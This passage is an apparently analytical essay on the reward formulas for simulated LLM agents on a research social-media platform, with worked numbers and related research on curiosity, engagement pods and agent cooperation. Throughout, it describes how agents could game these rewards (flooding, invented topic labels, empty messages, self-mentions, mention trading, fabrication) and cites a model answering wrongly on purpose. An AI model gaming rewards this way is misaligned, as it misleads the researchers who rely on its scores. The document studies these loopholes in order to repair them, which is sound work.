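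Moltbook does not instruct its agents to maximise upvotes, whereas Schneider and colleagues' platform puts the score in the agent's prompt with an instruction to raise it. The Moltbook results therefore do not rule out that a self-presentation reward would change content. They do suggest that likes alone have little effect on an LLM agent, and that any effect on Schneider and colleagues' platform probably depends on the prompt.

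### Possible repairs

The simplest way to stop flooding is to set β to 1, which removes the reward for posting itself. An agent would then post only if it expected more likes than dislikes. This would leave out people who enjoy expressing themselves regardless of the response. The agent's score would also depend entirely on how others vote, and Schneider and colleagues found that rewards that depend on other agents are harder to learn.

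A designer could instead keep the posting half and give it diminishing returns, so that each further post in a round earns less than the last. The returns have to diminish quickly. If each post earns half as much as the one before, and three posts still earn full marks for posting, then with β at 0.5 one universally liked post scores 0.73 and three ignored posts score 0.75. For the liked post to score higher, the first post has to earn at least 62% of the total credit for posting. If the first post earns all the credit, the scores are 0.94 and 0.75, and adding filler to a popular post lowers the score. An agent with nothing to say would still gain by posting once per round.

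The cost per action discussed earlier could also be applied to posts. With β at 0.5, each post currently adds 0.167 through the posting half. With a flat cost of 0.1, one universally liked post would score higher than three ignored ones, by 0.51 to 0.45. A cost above 0.167 would make silence the better choice for an agent that everybody ignores. But a flat cost only cancels part of a flat bonus, so reducing the weight of the posting half would have much the same effect.

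A penalty that rises with each post is more useful. If an agent loses 0.07 for the first post, 0.14 for the second and 0.21 for the third, it does best with two posts when nobody votes for it. This penalty resembles the effort cost in Lindström and colleagues' model, but their estimates are in likes and days, so a designer would have to refit it for a platform that runs in rounds.

None of these changes affects what a post contains. A designer could discourage fabrication by having another model check each post against a source and subtracting points for unsupported claims. El and Zou suggest using such checks during training, but warn that no single check can catch every kind of misbehaviour. For example, an agent that lost points only for invented numbers could switch to vague exaggeration.

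A prompt can also ask the agent to think before it posts. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) tested this with agents modelled on those of Chirper.ai, a social network for LLM agents. Agents that first had to consider a post's harmful effects were 43% less willing to re-share toxic posts. The experiment tested toxicity, not accuracy, and the instruction might work less well on an agent whose score depends on likes.

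Agents that never posted false claims would also be poor stand-ins for human users, who do post them and sometimes get many likes for them. It may be better to change the audience than the reward. If some voters had read the article behind a post, they could dislike an invented figure or correct it in a comment, and other agents could see the correction before voting on that author again. The author would then have a reason to be careful, provided the formula gave dislikes more weight than the revision does.

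## Rewarding information seeking: new topics and varied feeds

The interviewees described earlier used social media to find practical information. Schneider and colleagues define the motive more broadly, as discovering new topics while keeping one's reading varied. Their reward has a novelty half and a diversity half. Both depend on the agent's feed, meaning the posts, comments and direct messages that the platform shows it in a round. In the first version of the paper, the formula is

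(1 − β) × new topics / K + β × H / log K

K is the number of topics on the platform, and every item in the feed has one topic label. "New topics" is the number of topics in the feed that the agent has not seen in earlier rounds. H is the entropy of the feed's topics, which is high when the feed covers many topics evenly.

### Entropy and a worked example

Entropy measures how hard it is to guess an outcome. Suppose one person picks a random item from the feed, and another has to find its topic by asking yes-or-no questions. If the feed covers eight topics equally, each question can halve the list, so the second person needs three questions. The entropy is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) uses the same measure to score language models in a guessing game, where a good question removes many bits of entropy.

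When some topics are more common than others, the calculation starts from how surprising each one is. A topic that makes up a share p of the feed has a surprise of log₂(1/p). This is 1 bit for a topic that fills half the feed and about 4.3 bits for one that fills a twentieth. Entropy is the average surprise over all items:

H = p₁ × log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ × log₂(1/p₂) + …

A feed that covers five topics equally has an entropy of 2.32 bits. If one topic fills 80% of the feed and the others 5% each, the entropy drops to 1.12 bits, because anyone who guesses the dominant topic will usually be right. Entropy is highest, at log K, when a feed covers all K topics equally, so dividing by log K puts diversity on a scale from 0 to 1.

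The table shows the reward for several feeds when the platform has ten topics and β = 0.5.

| Feed | Novelty | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five unseen topics, equally common | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The same feed one round later | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Five familiar topics, one filling 80% of the feed | 0 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| All ten topics, unseen and equally common | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten topics, familiar and equally common | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
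| One familiar topic | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A topic can be new only once, when it adds 1/K to the novelty value. With a fixed list of K topics, the novelty values of all rounds add up to at most 1. With β at 0.5, an agent can earn at most 0.5 from novelty in a whole run, but up to 0.5 from diversity in every round, or 7.5 over 15 rounds. After the first few rounds, almost all of the reward comes from having a varied feed.

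### Exposure instead of search

The formula does not include any of the agent's own actions. The platform has no action for searching, following or choosing what to read, and all agents see the same public content. An agent that does nothing for 15 rounds gets almost the same feed, and so almost the same score, as one that asks questions in every round.

Agents can influence this score only by writing. A post on a new topic enters everyone's feed and raises the score of every agent new to that topic, whether or not the agent has any interest in information. In the planning prompt, agents with a large weight on this motive are told to prefer topics they have not seen recently, so agents that are supposed to look for information end up supplying it to others.

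Schneider and colleagues found that information seeking was typically the easiest reward to learn, and they explain that it is "primarily driven by exposure to new content". If so, a rising score is weak evidence that an agent has learned anything. A simple check would be to add an agent that always does nothing. If its score rose as fast as the others', the improvement must have come from the feed.

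The topic labels are another problem. The formula needs a fixed number of topics, but under the agents' prompt there is no fixed list and they may introduce new topics. If K stays at its starting value, both halves of the reward can exceed their intended maximum of 1. If K grows with each new label, agents can still inflate the score. Suppose a platform has ten topics, and 30 agents then publish 90 posts, each with its own new label. K rises to 100, novelty is 0.90, diversity is 0.98 and every agent scores 0.94. The posts could repeat the same argument under labels such as "carbon tax", "taxing carbon" and "carbon levies".

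If the list of topics is fixed, scores should fall once the agents have seen most of them. Scores generally rose instead. Invented topic labels could explain this, but the feed may also have become more evenly spread across topics.

An agent earns no reward for studying a single question closely. Suppose it wants to know whether carbon taxes reduce emissions, and its feed in the next round contains only 20 well-informed answers. If it has encountered the topic before, its reward for that round is 0.

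### What people want to know

Psychologists distinguish between two kinds of curiosity. *Curiosity and information-seeking behaviour* (Wilson, 2024), a review of the research, defines diversive curiosity as an interest in exploring unfamiliar topics and specific curiosity as a wish to resolve a gap in one's understanding. The reward is a reasonable proxy for diversive curiosity but does not account for specific curiosity.

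The best-known theory in the field centres on specific curiosity. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when a person notices a gap in their knowledge. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) defines an information gap as a question that a person is aware of but cannot answer with certainty. On this definition, someone who has never heard of ocean acidification has no gap concerning it. A post on the subject may open one, and the agent receives the novelty half of the reward for that post but not for a later one that answers the question.

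Golman and colleagues ran five online experiments in which 2,361 participants could choose whether to learn the answer to a riddle or their result on a test. The information was of no practical use to them. They were more inclined to look when the question seemed important, when it had come up recently and, in the test experiments, when they expected good news.

People can also prefer not to know. In *How People Decide What They Want to Know*, Sharot and Sunstein (2020) propose that people weigh how information will affect their actions, feelings and understanding of the world. They illustrate this with their own experiences in a separate essay, *Would You Want to Know?*. Sunstein's mother decided not to tell his father that he had a fatal brain tumour, because the news would have made him miserable and he could have done nothing about it. But Sharot immediately accepted a broad genetic test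 during pregnancy without knowing what she would do with the result.

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested this theory on 543 people in five studies. In the first, 80 participants imagined that friends and family had rated them on 40 traits, such as intelligence, and said which ratings they would like to see. They were more eager to see a rating if they thought it would be useful, if they expected to feel better for knowing it, and if they often thought about the trait. A model with these three factors fitted their choices better than 13 alternatives, some of which included how confident people were about what they would find out. About three quarters of people weighted one factor at least 1.25 times as heavily as either of the others, and each factor was dominant for a fair number of people.

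The finding about frequent thoughts conflicts with the novelty half of the reward, since these participants wanted to know more about what they already thought about often. The reward also leaves out feelings. Kelly and Sharot cite a survey in which about half the respondents wanted to know the estimated global temperature in 2100 and half did not. That would be an important difference between users on a platform where everyone discusses climate change, but the reward gives a post with the estimate the same value for all of them. Still, wanting to see imaginary ratings of oneself is quite different from browsing a feed, and records of what people click on would be more direct evidence.

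### Why curious agents are drawn to noise

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long rewarded agents for new or surprising observations, hoping that curiosity will lead them to explore and find things worth learning. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested this in 54 environments, most of them video games. The agent's model predicted what would happen next, and the reward was −log p, where p is the probability it had assigned to what actually happened. Agents with no other reward still learned a good deal. One version outscored a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games.

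Burda and colleagues then demonstrated a weakness known as the noisy-TV problem. In a maze of nine rooms, agents rewarded only for reaching the last room never found it, while agents with an added curiosity reward usually did. The researchers next put a television in the maze and let the agents switch it to a random channel. Because the agents couldn't predict the channel, switching remained surprising. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

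The problem remains even with a perfect model, because the average surprise then equals the entropy of what happens next. The diversity half of the information-seeking reward rewards entropy directly. A feed of meaningless posts spread evenly over the ten topics would get the maximum diversity score. An agent on the platform cannot choose such a feed the way the agents in the maze could choose the television, but the platform's agents could create one together by labelling their posts at random.

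*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) dates both the problem and its first proposed solution to 1991. The solution was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Under this rule, an agent earns nothing for watching a random television, since practice does not make the television easier to predict. Many later methods still rewarded some form of surprise. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents could watch a noisy television from anywhere in a maze, and watching it was the most rewarding option under both an established curiosity method and the paper's improved version.

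Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, worked out exactly which rewards have this flaw in a simple example. A machine has an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and playing with a display of random digits and colours. The agent already knows the odds for the display, so it has nothing to learn there.

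An agent that maximises surprise chooses the display. An agent rewarded more for observations it has rarely seen does the same if the run is long enough. An agent that maximises information gain, the expected fall in its uncertainty about the alarm, chooses to inspect. The novelty half of the social media reward resembles the reward for rare observations, and the diversity half resembles the reward for surprise, so adding the two offers no obvious protection against noise. Viteri and colleagues analysed the best possible behaviour under each reward, which an agent may not discover in practice.

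Their second example shows that the choice of measure matters. The agent can learn four unknown yes-or-no facts at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the total amount by which the agent's probabilities change, each fact learned separately earns 1, for a total of 3. Learning all four together earns only 1.875, so the agent prefers to learn less. With information gain, the reward is 4 bits for the four facts and 3 bits for the three, whether the agent learns them together or separately.

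An agent rewarded for information gain can also get stuck on random events, which *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates with a die. If the number on top counts as a fact about the world, every throw provides about 2.6 bits of information, so the agent can keep earning reward by throwing the die forever. A designer can avoid this by deciding in advance which questions the agent is rewarded for answering.

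### Information gain for language models

Since 2025, researchers have used information gain to train language models that search for answers. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes one such method, IGPO, which gives a step credit if it makes success more likely. According to the survey, the method's main limitation is that it needs a reliable estimate of that likelihood after every step.

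During training, researchers can often get such an estimate because they know the right answer. They measure the probability a model assigns to that answer before and after it reads a search result. *A²TGPO* (2026) reports that this takes one extra pass through the model per step. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen copy of the model for the measurement, so training the agent does not change how the probability is measured.

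The comparison also needs a suitable baseline. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the documents the model found with random documents retrieved for other questions, because extra text in the prompt alone may affect a model's confidence. *Dr. Free* (2026) applies a similar idea to the questions used in training, crediting a question only if the intended evidence makes the answer more likely than every shortcut tested does.

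Two methods reward a model for asking people instead of searching documents, which is closer to what happens on a social network. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a clarifying question by how much the reply raises the log-probability of what the user really wants. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) trains one model to question a simulated user about their goal and to check facts with a separate verifier.

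All these methods rely on a known correct answer or goal. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, reward both an increase in the probability of the correct answer and a correct final answer. They explain that simply rewarding a fall in uncertainty would also reward a model for becoming confident in a wrong answer.

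With a 3-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 29.9% to 34.6%. Increasing the weight on information gain beyond its best setting reduced accuracy to between 30% and 32%. Information gain therefore worked best here as a supplement to a reward for the final result.

### A reward for answering a question

A simulated social media user could receive a similar reward. At the start of a run, the designer gives each agent a question with m possible answers. The agent can ask it in a post or a direct message, and others can reply. After each round, a separate language model with fixed parameters estimates the probability of each answer twice. The first estimate uses everything the agent has read except the new replies, and the second includes them. The reward is

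(H before − H after) / log m

where H is now the entropy of the possible answers instead of the feed's topics. Suppose a question has four answers that start out equally likely. If the replies raise one of them to 70% and lower the others to 10% each, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1.36 and the reward is 0.32. An agent that never asks gets no replies and earns nothing, however varied its feed.

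A good reply can also raise uncertainty. If the next reply makes a second answer as likely as the first, at 40% each, the reward is −0.18, even though a person who discovers that they were too sure has learned something. But setting negative rewards to zero would let replies that alternately raised and lowered the uncertainty earn points indefinitely.

The estimates should come from a separate model because an agent could otherwise raise its score by claiming to be certain. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and Motani, 2026) shows that a poorly designed reward for well-judged confidence can also lead a model to answer incorrectly on purpose, because it can then accurately report very low confidence.

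Agents can still become confident in a wrong answer, but this matters less in a simulated person than in a search assistant, because false answers also satisfy people's curiosity. A designer who wants agents to seek the truth could instead reward the probability they assign to the correct answer, if there is one.

The measuring model can already answer many questions confidently before any replies arrive, which leaves no uncertainty for the replies to remove. Questions about the simulated world would work better, such as "When will this fictional town vote on the wind farm?", with different agents having different parts of the answer. They would also resemble the practical searches that interviewees described.

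The amount of computation needed for measurement depends on how the model gives its estimates. With 30 agents and 15 rounds, two estimates per agent per round come to 900 per run. If the answers are fixed options and the model's probabilities are available, each estimate takes a single pass. Free-form answers take more computation, since Hu and colleagues sample 12 answers per estimate and use another model to group those that mean the same thing. At that rate, a run would need 10,800 sampled answers, or eight for every action the agents take.

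Agents may also run out of things to ask. *BALAR* (2026) measured how much uncertainty each question to a user removed, and on one of three tasks the gains levelled off after about 20 questions. An agent on the platform has up to 45 actions in a run, so it might need a new question partway through.

This reward would still treat all uncertainty alike, whereas people care more about some questions than others. Golman and colleagues give the example of two football games in overtime with identical odds, where someone who has watched one from the beginning will be more curious about how that one ends. A designer could approximate this by giving each agent several questions and weighting them by their importance to its persona. Some weights could be negative, for questions an agent would rather not have answered, such as how hot it will be in 2100.

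## Rewarding contact and coordination: messages, mentions and replies

A reward for getting a question answered works only if other agents reply. The social interaction and coordination rewards on Schneider and colleagues' platform similarly depend on other agents.

### The social interaction reward

Schneider and colleagues describe interacting with others and maintaining social ties as primary reasons for using social media. Their reward for this motive has the same two halves in both versions of the paper:

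(1 − β) × direct exchanges sent / N + β × direct exchanges received / all direct exchanges

N is again the number of actions per round. A direct exchange is a direct message or a comment on a user's post, and the last divisor is the total number of direct exchanges on the platform in that round. An agent fully controls the sending half, while the receiving half depends on the other agents. An agent that uses all three actions on comments and messages gets the full score for sending, whatever it writes and whether or not anyone responds.

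The table shows some scores for a platform with 30 agents, three actions per round and β = 0.5.

| Situation | Sending | Receiving | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents send three and receive three | 1 | 0.033 | 0.52 |
| The agent sends three and receives none | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| The agent sends none and receives three of the others' 87 | 0 | 0.034 | 0.02 |
| Two agents send each other three, and all others are silent | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
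| The agent sends three, and all others write only to it | 1 | 0.967 | 0.98 |

Every direct exchange has one recipient, so the agents' received shares add up to 1. With 30 agents, the average share is therefore about 0.033, whether they send one message in total or 90. The average score on the platform cannot exceed 0.52 when β is 0.5, or 0.13 when β is 0.9.

The formula measures an agent's share of the platform's attention, which is closer to popularity than to company, so an agent's reward falls when other agents talk more among themselves. An agent that receives three messages gets 0.10 for the receiving half if the platform carried 30 direct exchanges that round, but only 0.033 if it carried 90. The people Whiting and Williams interviewed wanted to keep in touch with family and friends, and they wouldn't become lonelier because two other people talked all evening.

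Social interaction and coordination were the hard-to-learn rewards mentioned earlier. Schneider and colleagues conclude that some objectives are "unattainable in principle" because an agent would have to control other agents to achieve them. An agent can invite a reply but can't force one. But the average score would have the same limit even if one program chose all 90 actions, so the limit isn't caused by a lack of control. A flat average therefore doesn't show that the agents failed to become more sociable. The number of agents that received at least one message would be a better indicator.

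A designer could remove the limit by dividing the number of exchanges an agent receives by N and capping the result at 1. If everyone then sent and received three messages, everyone would score 1. The two friends in the table would score 1 whatever the others did.

### The coordination reward and a repaired loophole

Schneider and colleagues define coordination as behaviour that fosters direct interaction and reciprocity. In the first version of the paper, the reward is

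(1 − β) × posts and comments that mention the agent / all posts and comments + β × replies / people who messaged the agent last round

A reply is any direct message to someone who sent the agent a direct message in the previous round. The formula counted every reply, including repeated replies to the same person. If one person had written to an agent and it sent three messages back, the reply half came to 3, although its intended maximum was 1. An agent with one correspondent therefore had a reason to use every action to message that person.

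The revision counts the people the agent answered, so second and third messages to the same person add nothing to the score. The first version divided by zero when an agent had received no messages. The revision uses a divisor of at least 1, so that agent scores 0 for the reply half.

Giving zero to an agent that received no messages makes the score computable, but it treats that agent like one that ignored all its messages, even though it had no opportunity to reply. Popular agents are also at a disadvantage, because an agent with ten correspondents and three actions can earn at most 0.3. A high score is easiest to earn with a single regular correspondent. If two agents send each other one message per round, each message answers the last one and gives the recipient something to answer, so both earn the full score for replying in every round after the first.

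Unlike a direct message, a post can mention many agents, so the shares of mentions don't have to add up to 1 and all agents can score highly at once. Suppose each of the 30 agents sends one message to a fixed partner and publishes two posts that mention everyone else. Each agent then appears in 58 of the 60 posts and replies to the only agent that messages it. With β at 0.5, every agent scores 0.98, even though the group has achieved nothing together. Since Schneider and colleagues found coordination hard to learn, their agents probably never reached this arrangement.

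### Loopholes that remain

Counting people instead of replies removes the reward for repetition, but the formulas still don't account for message content or, in some cases, the sender. The table lists behaviours that can raise a score in the revised version and compares them with the published prompts.

| Behaviour | What it raises | Relevant rule in the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sending messages with almost no content | Sending half of social interaction, reply half of coordination | Each message needs a topic and a tone, but no minimum content |
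| Commenting on one's own posts | Both halves of social interaction | The post must be on a list of posts open to comments |
| Mentioning oneself | Mention half of coordination | None, though the examples are a post's author and a listed user |
| Trading mentions | Mention half of coordination | The coach's tips must state whether to invite others to mention the agent back |

The program fills in the lists of users and posts. If it leaves out the agent's own name and posts, it closes the second loophole and makes self-mentions less likely. The prompts also have slots for reward definitions and coaching guidelines, which may add further rules.

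If 90 posts and comments appear in a round on a busy platform, an agent that mentions itself in three posts scores only 3/90, or 0.033, for the mention half. Trading mentions with a single partner gives the same score. Each member scores more in a larger group. If ten agents write three posts each and mention all the other members in every post, each agent appears in 27 of the 90 items and scores 0.30.

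The prompts encourage such trades. Coaching improved late coordination scores, and Schneider and colleagues suggest that it helped agents choose better targets. Scores may also have improved because agents asked for mentions and got them.

### How people trade likes and comments

People form similar groups, called "pods", whose members like and comment on each other's Instagram posts to make them more popular. In *The Pod People*, Weerasinghe, Flanigan and colleagues (2020) studied pods run as Telegram chat groups. Before submitting a link to a post, members must interact with other members' posts as the pod's rules require. Bots often enforce these rules and may remove members who don't reciprocate.

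Weerasinghe and colleagues collected 1.8 million posts that users had submitted to more than 400 pods. Half the pods had no more than 156 members, but the largest had over 17,000. A classifier trained to recognise pod posts relied heavily on generic praise in the comments, such as "great", "nice" and "love". Comments on other posts were more conversational.

To find out whether pods work, Weerasinghe and colleagues looked at posts that users had apparently not submitted to one. After joining a pod, 70% of users received at least twice as many comments on these posts as before. The classifier missed about 13% of pod posts, so some of the comments may still have come from pods. People who join pods may also be promoting themselves in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not run a randomised experiment to establish causality.

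In *Influencer Cartels* (2024), Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar explain why influencers form engagement pods. Commenting on a post benefits the poster by drawing attention to it, but the commenter gets little in return. Without a pod, influencers therefore comment less than would be best for them as a group. A pod overcomes this free-rider problem by requiring every member to comment, but it may produce too many comments from people with no interest in the subject.

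Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar compared six general pods, which were open to any subject, with three topic pods, which accepted only certain subjects. They measured how similar each commenter's posts were to those of the person they commented on. They estimate that an advertiser who pays for pod engagement as if it were natural gets 3–18% of the value from general pods and 60–85% from topic pods.

The social interaction reward removes the free-rider problem differently, by rewarding agents directly for every comment they send. It has no check on comment quality, whereas the pods in both studies had some. Members of the pods Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar studied had to write "meaningful comments", and some pods in the earlier study required comments to relate to the caption or reach a certain length. A simulation could have a separate model judge whether each message responds to something its recipient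 wrote, and count only those that do. With 30 agents, this would take at most 90 judgements per round.

The reward could also give more credit for exchanges between agents with similar interests, using the similarity measure from the pod study. However, researchers often run these simulations to see whether like-minded users find each other. If the reward encouraged this, researchers could not tell whether the agents would have done it anyway.

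### Rewards for a joint outcome

Coordination usually means more than being in contact. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) use the word for situations in which agents work towards a shared objective and their interests don't conflict. They distinguish it from cooperation in a social dilemma, where each agent would gain by letting others contribute instead. Mentions and replies may help agents coordinate or cooperate, but they aren't evidence that agents have done so. For example, thirty people can agree on the date of a march after reading one post, or exchange hundreds of messages and still turn up on different days.

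A reward for the joint outcome would depend on how many agents agree. Each agent could name a date at the end of the round, and its reward would be the share of other agents who named the same one. If 20 choose Saturday and 10 choose Sunday, those who chose Saturday get 19/29, or 0.66, and the others get 9/29, or 0.31. If all choose Saturday, everyone gets 1. Sending a message earns no reward in itself, so an agent has no reason to send empty ones.

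The matching game described earlier, in which agents had to pick the same letter, works on this principle. With one prompt, every run settled on the letter M, which shows a risk: agents built on the same model may agree without communicating because they share a default answer. A designer could prevent this by telling each agent about different dates when some people are unavailable.

When reaching the outcome takes effort, a shared payoff can create a social dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a standard example, the public goods game. Three players each have one unit, which they can keep or contribute. Contributions are multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally among all three. If all contribute, each ends up with 1.5. If one keeps its unit while the others contribute, it gets 2 and they get 1 each. Keeping the unit is always better for the individual, but if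 everyone keeps it, each has only 1.

Earlier language models often cooperated in such situations anyway. *Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) tested eight models and found that most did not act purely out of self-interest. But when Tewolde and colleagues tested six recent models on four one-off dilemmas, all six models defected throughout. Shared payoffs alone are therefore unlikely to make current models cooperate.

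Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games in four ways: repeating the game with the same partner, showing each player its new partner's record, letting players delegate their decision to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts. Contracts and mediation worked best.

A prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract helps. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. Suppose both agree that anyone who defects gives the other 2. A lone defector then gets 1 and its partner 2, so even an entirely selfish agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other player does.

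### Utilities with social or moral terms

Instead of changing the rules, a designer can change what an agent values. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to an agent's preferences. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, trained GPT-4o to follow two such functions. The agent they call *homo economicus* values only its own payoff. *Homo moralis* also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does:

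(1 − κ) × own expected payoff + κ × own expected payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The weight κ was 0.5 for the moral agent. Lu and colleagues described behaviour with a more general function, which also subtracts points for envy when the other player gets more and for guilt when the agent gets more.

The training examples came from a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which one player moves first and the other responds. Each player is equally likely to have either role. In one example, each player gets 81 if both cooperate and 38 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and its partner gets 34. A selfish second mover always defects, since it gets 90 instead of 81 if the first mover cooperated, and 38 instead of 34 if the first mover defected.

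A selfish agent that moves first has to estimate how the other player will respond. Lu and colleagues had it assume that the other player would cooperate 28% of the time after cooperation and 11% after defection, which is what human participants in an earlier study had expected on average. Under these assumptions, cooperating yields an average payoff of 47.16, compared with 43.72 for defecting. The selfish agent should therefore cooperate when moving first and defect when moving second.

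The moral agent also evaluates that strategy as if both players used it. Each would get 34 when moving first and 90 when moving second, an average of 62. If both returned cooperation instead, each would get 81. With κ at 0.5, this difference outweighs the potential gain from exploiting a cooperative partner.

Lu and colleagues generated 400 worked examples for each type of agent, with different payoffs, and trained the model to reproduce both the reasoning and the answer. The table gives cooperation rates across six versions of the game.

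| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| *Homo economicus* | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| *Homo moralis* | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The moral agent returned cooperation 89% of the time on average, but only 32% of the time in one of the six games and every time in the other five. In the exception, mutual cooperation gives each player 45, while a lone defector gets 90 and its partner 10. If both players exploit each other whenever they move second, they average 50, so the formula no longer favours returning cooperation. The agent had evidently learned more than a general rule to cooperate.

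The selfish agent was less consistent. It always cooperated when moving first, even though this was a poor choice given the response it predicted from the other player. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too many games in which cooperating first was correct. The agent may have copied that answer instead of working it out.

A test outside the training games also raises doubts about the moral agent. Lu and colleagues had pairs of agents set prices as competing sellers. The moral agents charged less than the selfish ones, and when the prompt emphasised competition, they charged less than the standard competitive prediction. Lu and colleagues suggest that moral preferences may encourage competition. But the formula counts only the agent's own payoff, and if both sellers use the same strategy, each earns most by charging the monopoly price. An agent that applied the formula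 literally should therefore have charged more. The training may instead have taught the model behaviour it associates with morality, such as fairness to customers.

Lu and colleagues also tried describing the two kinds of preference in the prompt, without training or formulas. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates in both cases, and payoffs had little effect on its choices. Two smaller OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, behaved much like *homo economicus* without any training. The effect of a social preference therefore depends on the model a designer adds it to.

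On Schneider and colleagues' platform, a moral term would not repair a faulty reward. The term only makes an agent consider what it would earn itself if everyone acted alike. If every agent mentioned every other agent, all their coordination scores would rise, so the term would give each agent even more reason to do so. The payoffs therefore still have to measure something worthwhile.

### Reputation and cooperation

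People often cooperate with strangers without contracts or special training because their behaviour affects how others treat them later. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) distinguishes direct reciprocity, in which the same two agents meet repeatedly and return each other's favours, from indirect reciprocity, in which agents help those known to have helped others. Indirect reciprocity depends on reputations, so it needs a way to spread information about past behaviour.

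Ren and colleagues tested this with 20 agents built on GPT-4o mini, the model Schneider and colleagues used. After each encounter, an agent described its partner's reputation in words and rated it from −1 to 1. It could then pass on gossip and decide whether to stay connected to that partner. The agents faced three dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving programme, and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the returns. The table gives average cooperation rates for the last five rounds, over five runs of each condition.

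| Condition | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputation | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those with bad ones. These effects are large, but reputation may not account for all of them. Agents with the reputation system also had to assess their own reputation after every encounter, which may have reminded them that cooperation was expected. A condition in which agents wrote these assessments but nobody used them would separate the two explanations.

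Gossip added little here, perhaps because each of the 20 agents soon meets most of the others and can judge them directly. It may matter more among strangers. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes work in which gossip could sustain cooperation among self-interested LLM agents when each read the others' messages before acting.

Models differ in how they use reputation. *SODE* (2026) reports that LLM agents generally cooperated more with partners who had high public scores, and that reasoning models distinguished more sharply between good and bad partners than instruction-trained models did. The reasoning models also cooperated more when they had no information about reputation, 60% of the time compared with 20%. That conflicts with the near-total defection Lu and colleagues found in o3-mini and o4-mini, so whether an agent uses a reasoning model does not reliably predict how it will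 treat strangers. When Tewolde and colleagues changed partners between rounds, the cooperation they had achieved through repeated play fell drastically, even though players could see their new partners' records.

LLM agents may also be too lenient for reputation to work well over long periods. About 90% of the gossip in Ren and colleagues' energy-saving scenario was positive, whereas human gossip tends to be more critical. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) finds that, in groups where everyone can see each other's reputations, stable cooperation requires members to help when all the others have good reputations and to stop as soon as one does not. Current language models asked to judge reputations tended to be too forgiving to prevent exploitation reliably.

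Adding reputations to a simulated social network could discourage agents from sending empty messages, provided that sending them lowers an agent's reputation. But under the coordination reward, agents might instead lose reputation for failing to return a mention. Reputation would then serve the same purpose as the bots in Instagram pods, which exclude members who don't reciprocate.

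## Rewarding emotional support: the tone of received messages

Emotional support is the only one of the five rewards that depends directly on a message's wording. The social interaction and coordination rewards count messages regardless of what they say. A program gives each direct message and comment a sentiment score from −1 (hostile) to +1 (positive), and an agent's reward depends on the scores of those it receives that round.

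### Two versions of the formula

In the first version of the paper, the reward is

½ × (1 + (P + β × H) / (P + |β| × H + ε))

P is the sum of the positive sentiment scores the agent received, and H is the sum of the negative scores without their minus signs. The term |β| is β without its sign, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Unlike the other trade-off parameters, this β can be negative. Schneider and colleagues explain that a negative β penalises hostility, while a positive one represents a platform where hostility adds to engagement.

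When β is positive, the numerator and denominator differ only by ε, so an agent scores close to 1 as soon as it receives any message that isn't neutral, even if every message is an insult. Schneider and colleagues write that an inbox dominated by one tone should score close to 1 and a balanced one about 0.5, but no value of β produces both results. A balanced inbox scores close to 1 when β is 1. It scores 0.5 when β is −1, but a purely hostile inbox then scores 0.

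The revision is simpler. If the agent received any messages or comments, its reward is

(1 + average sentiment) / 2

and if it received none, its reward is 0. The table compares the two versions, ignoring ε.

| What the agent receives | First version, β = 1 | First version, β = −1 | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| A neutral "ok" (0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One faintly friendly message (+0.1) | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |
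| One warm message (+0.8) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten warm messages (+0.8 each) | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One warm message (+0.8) and an "ok" | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |
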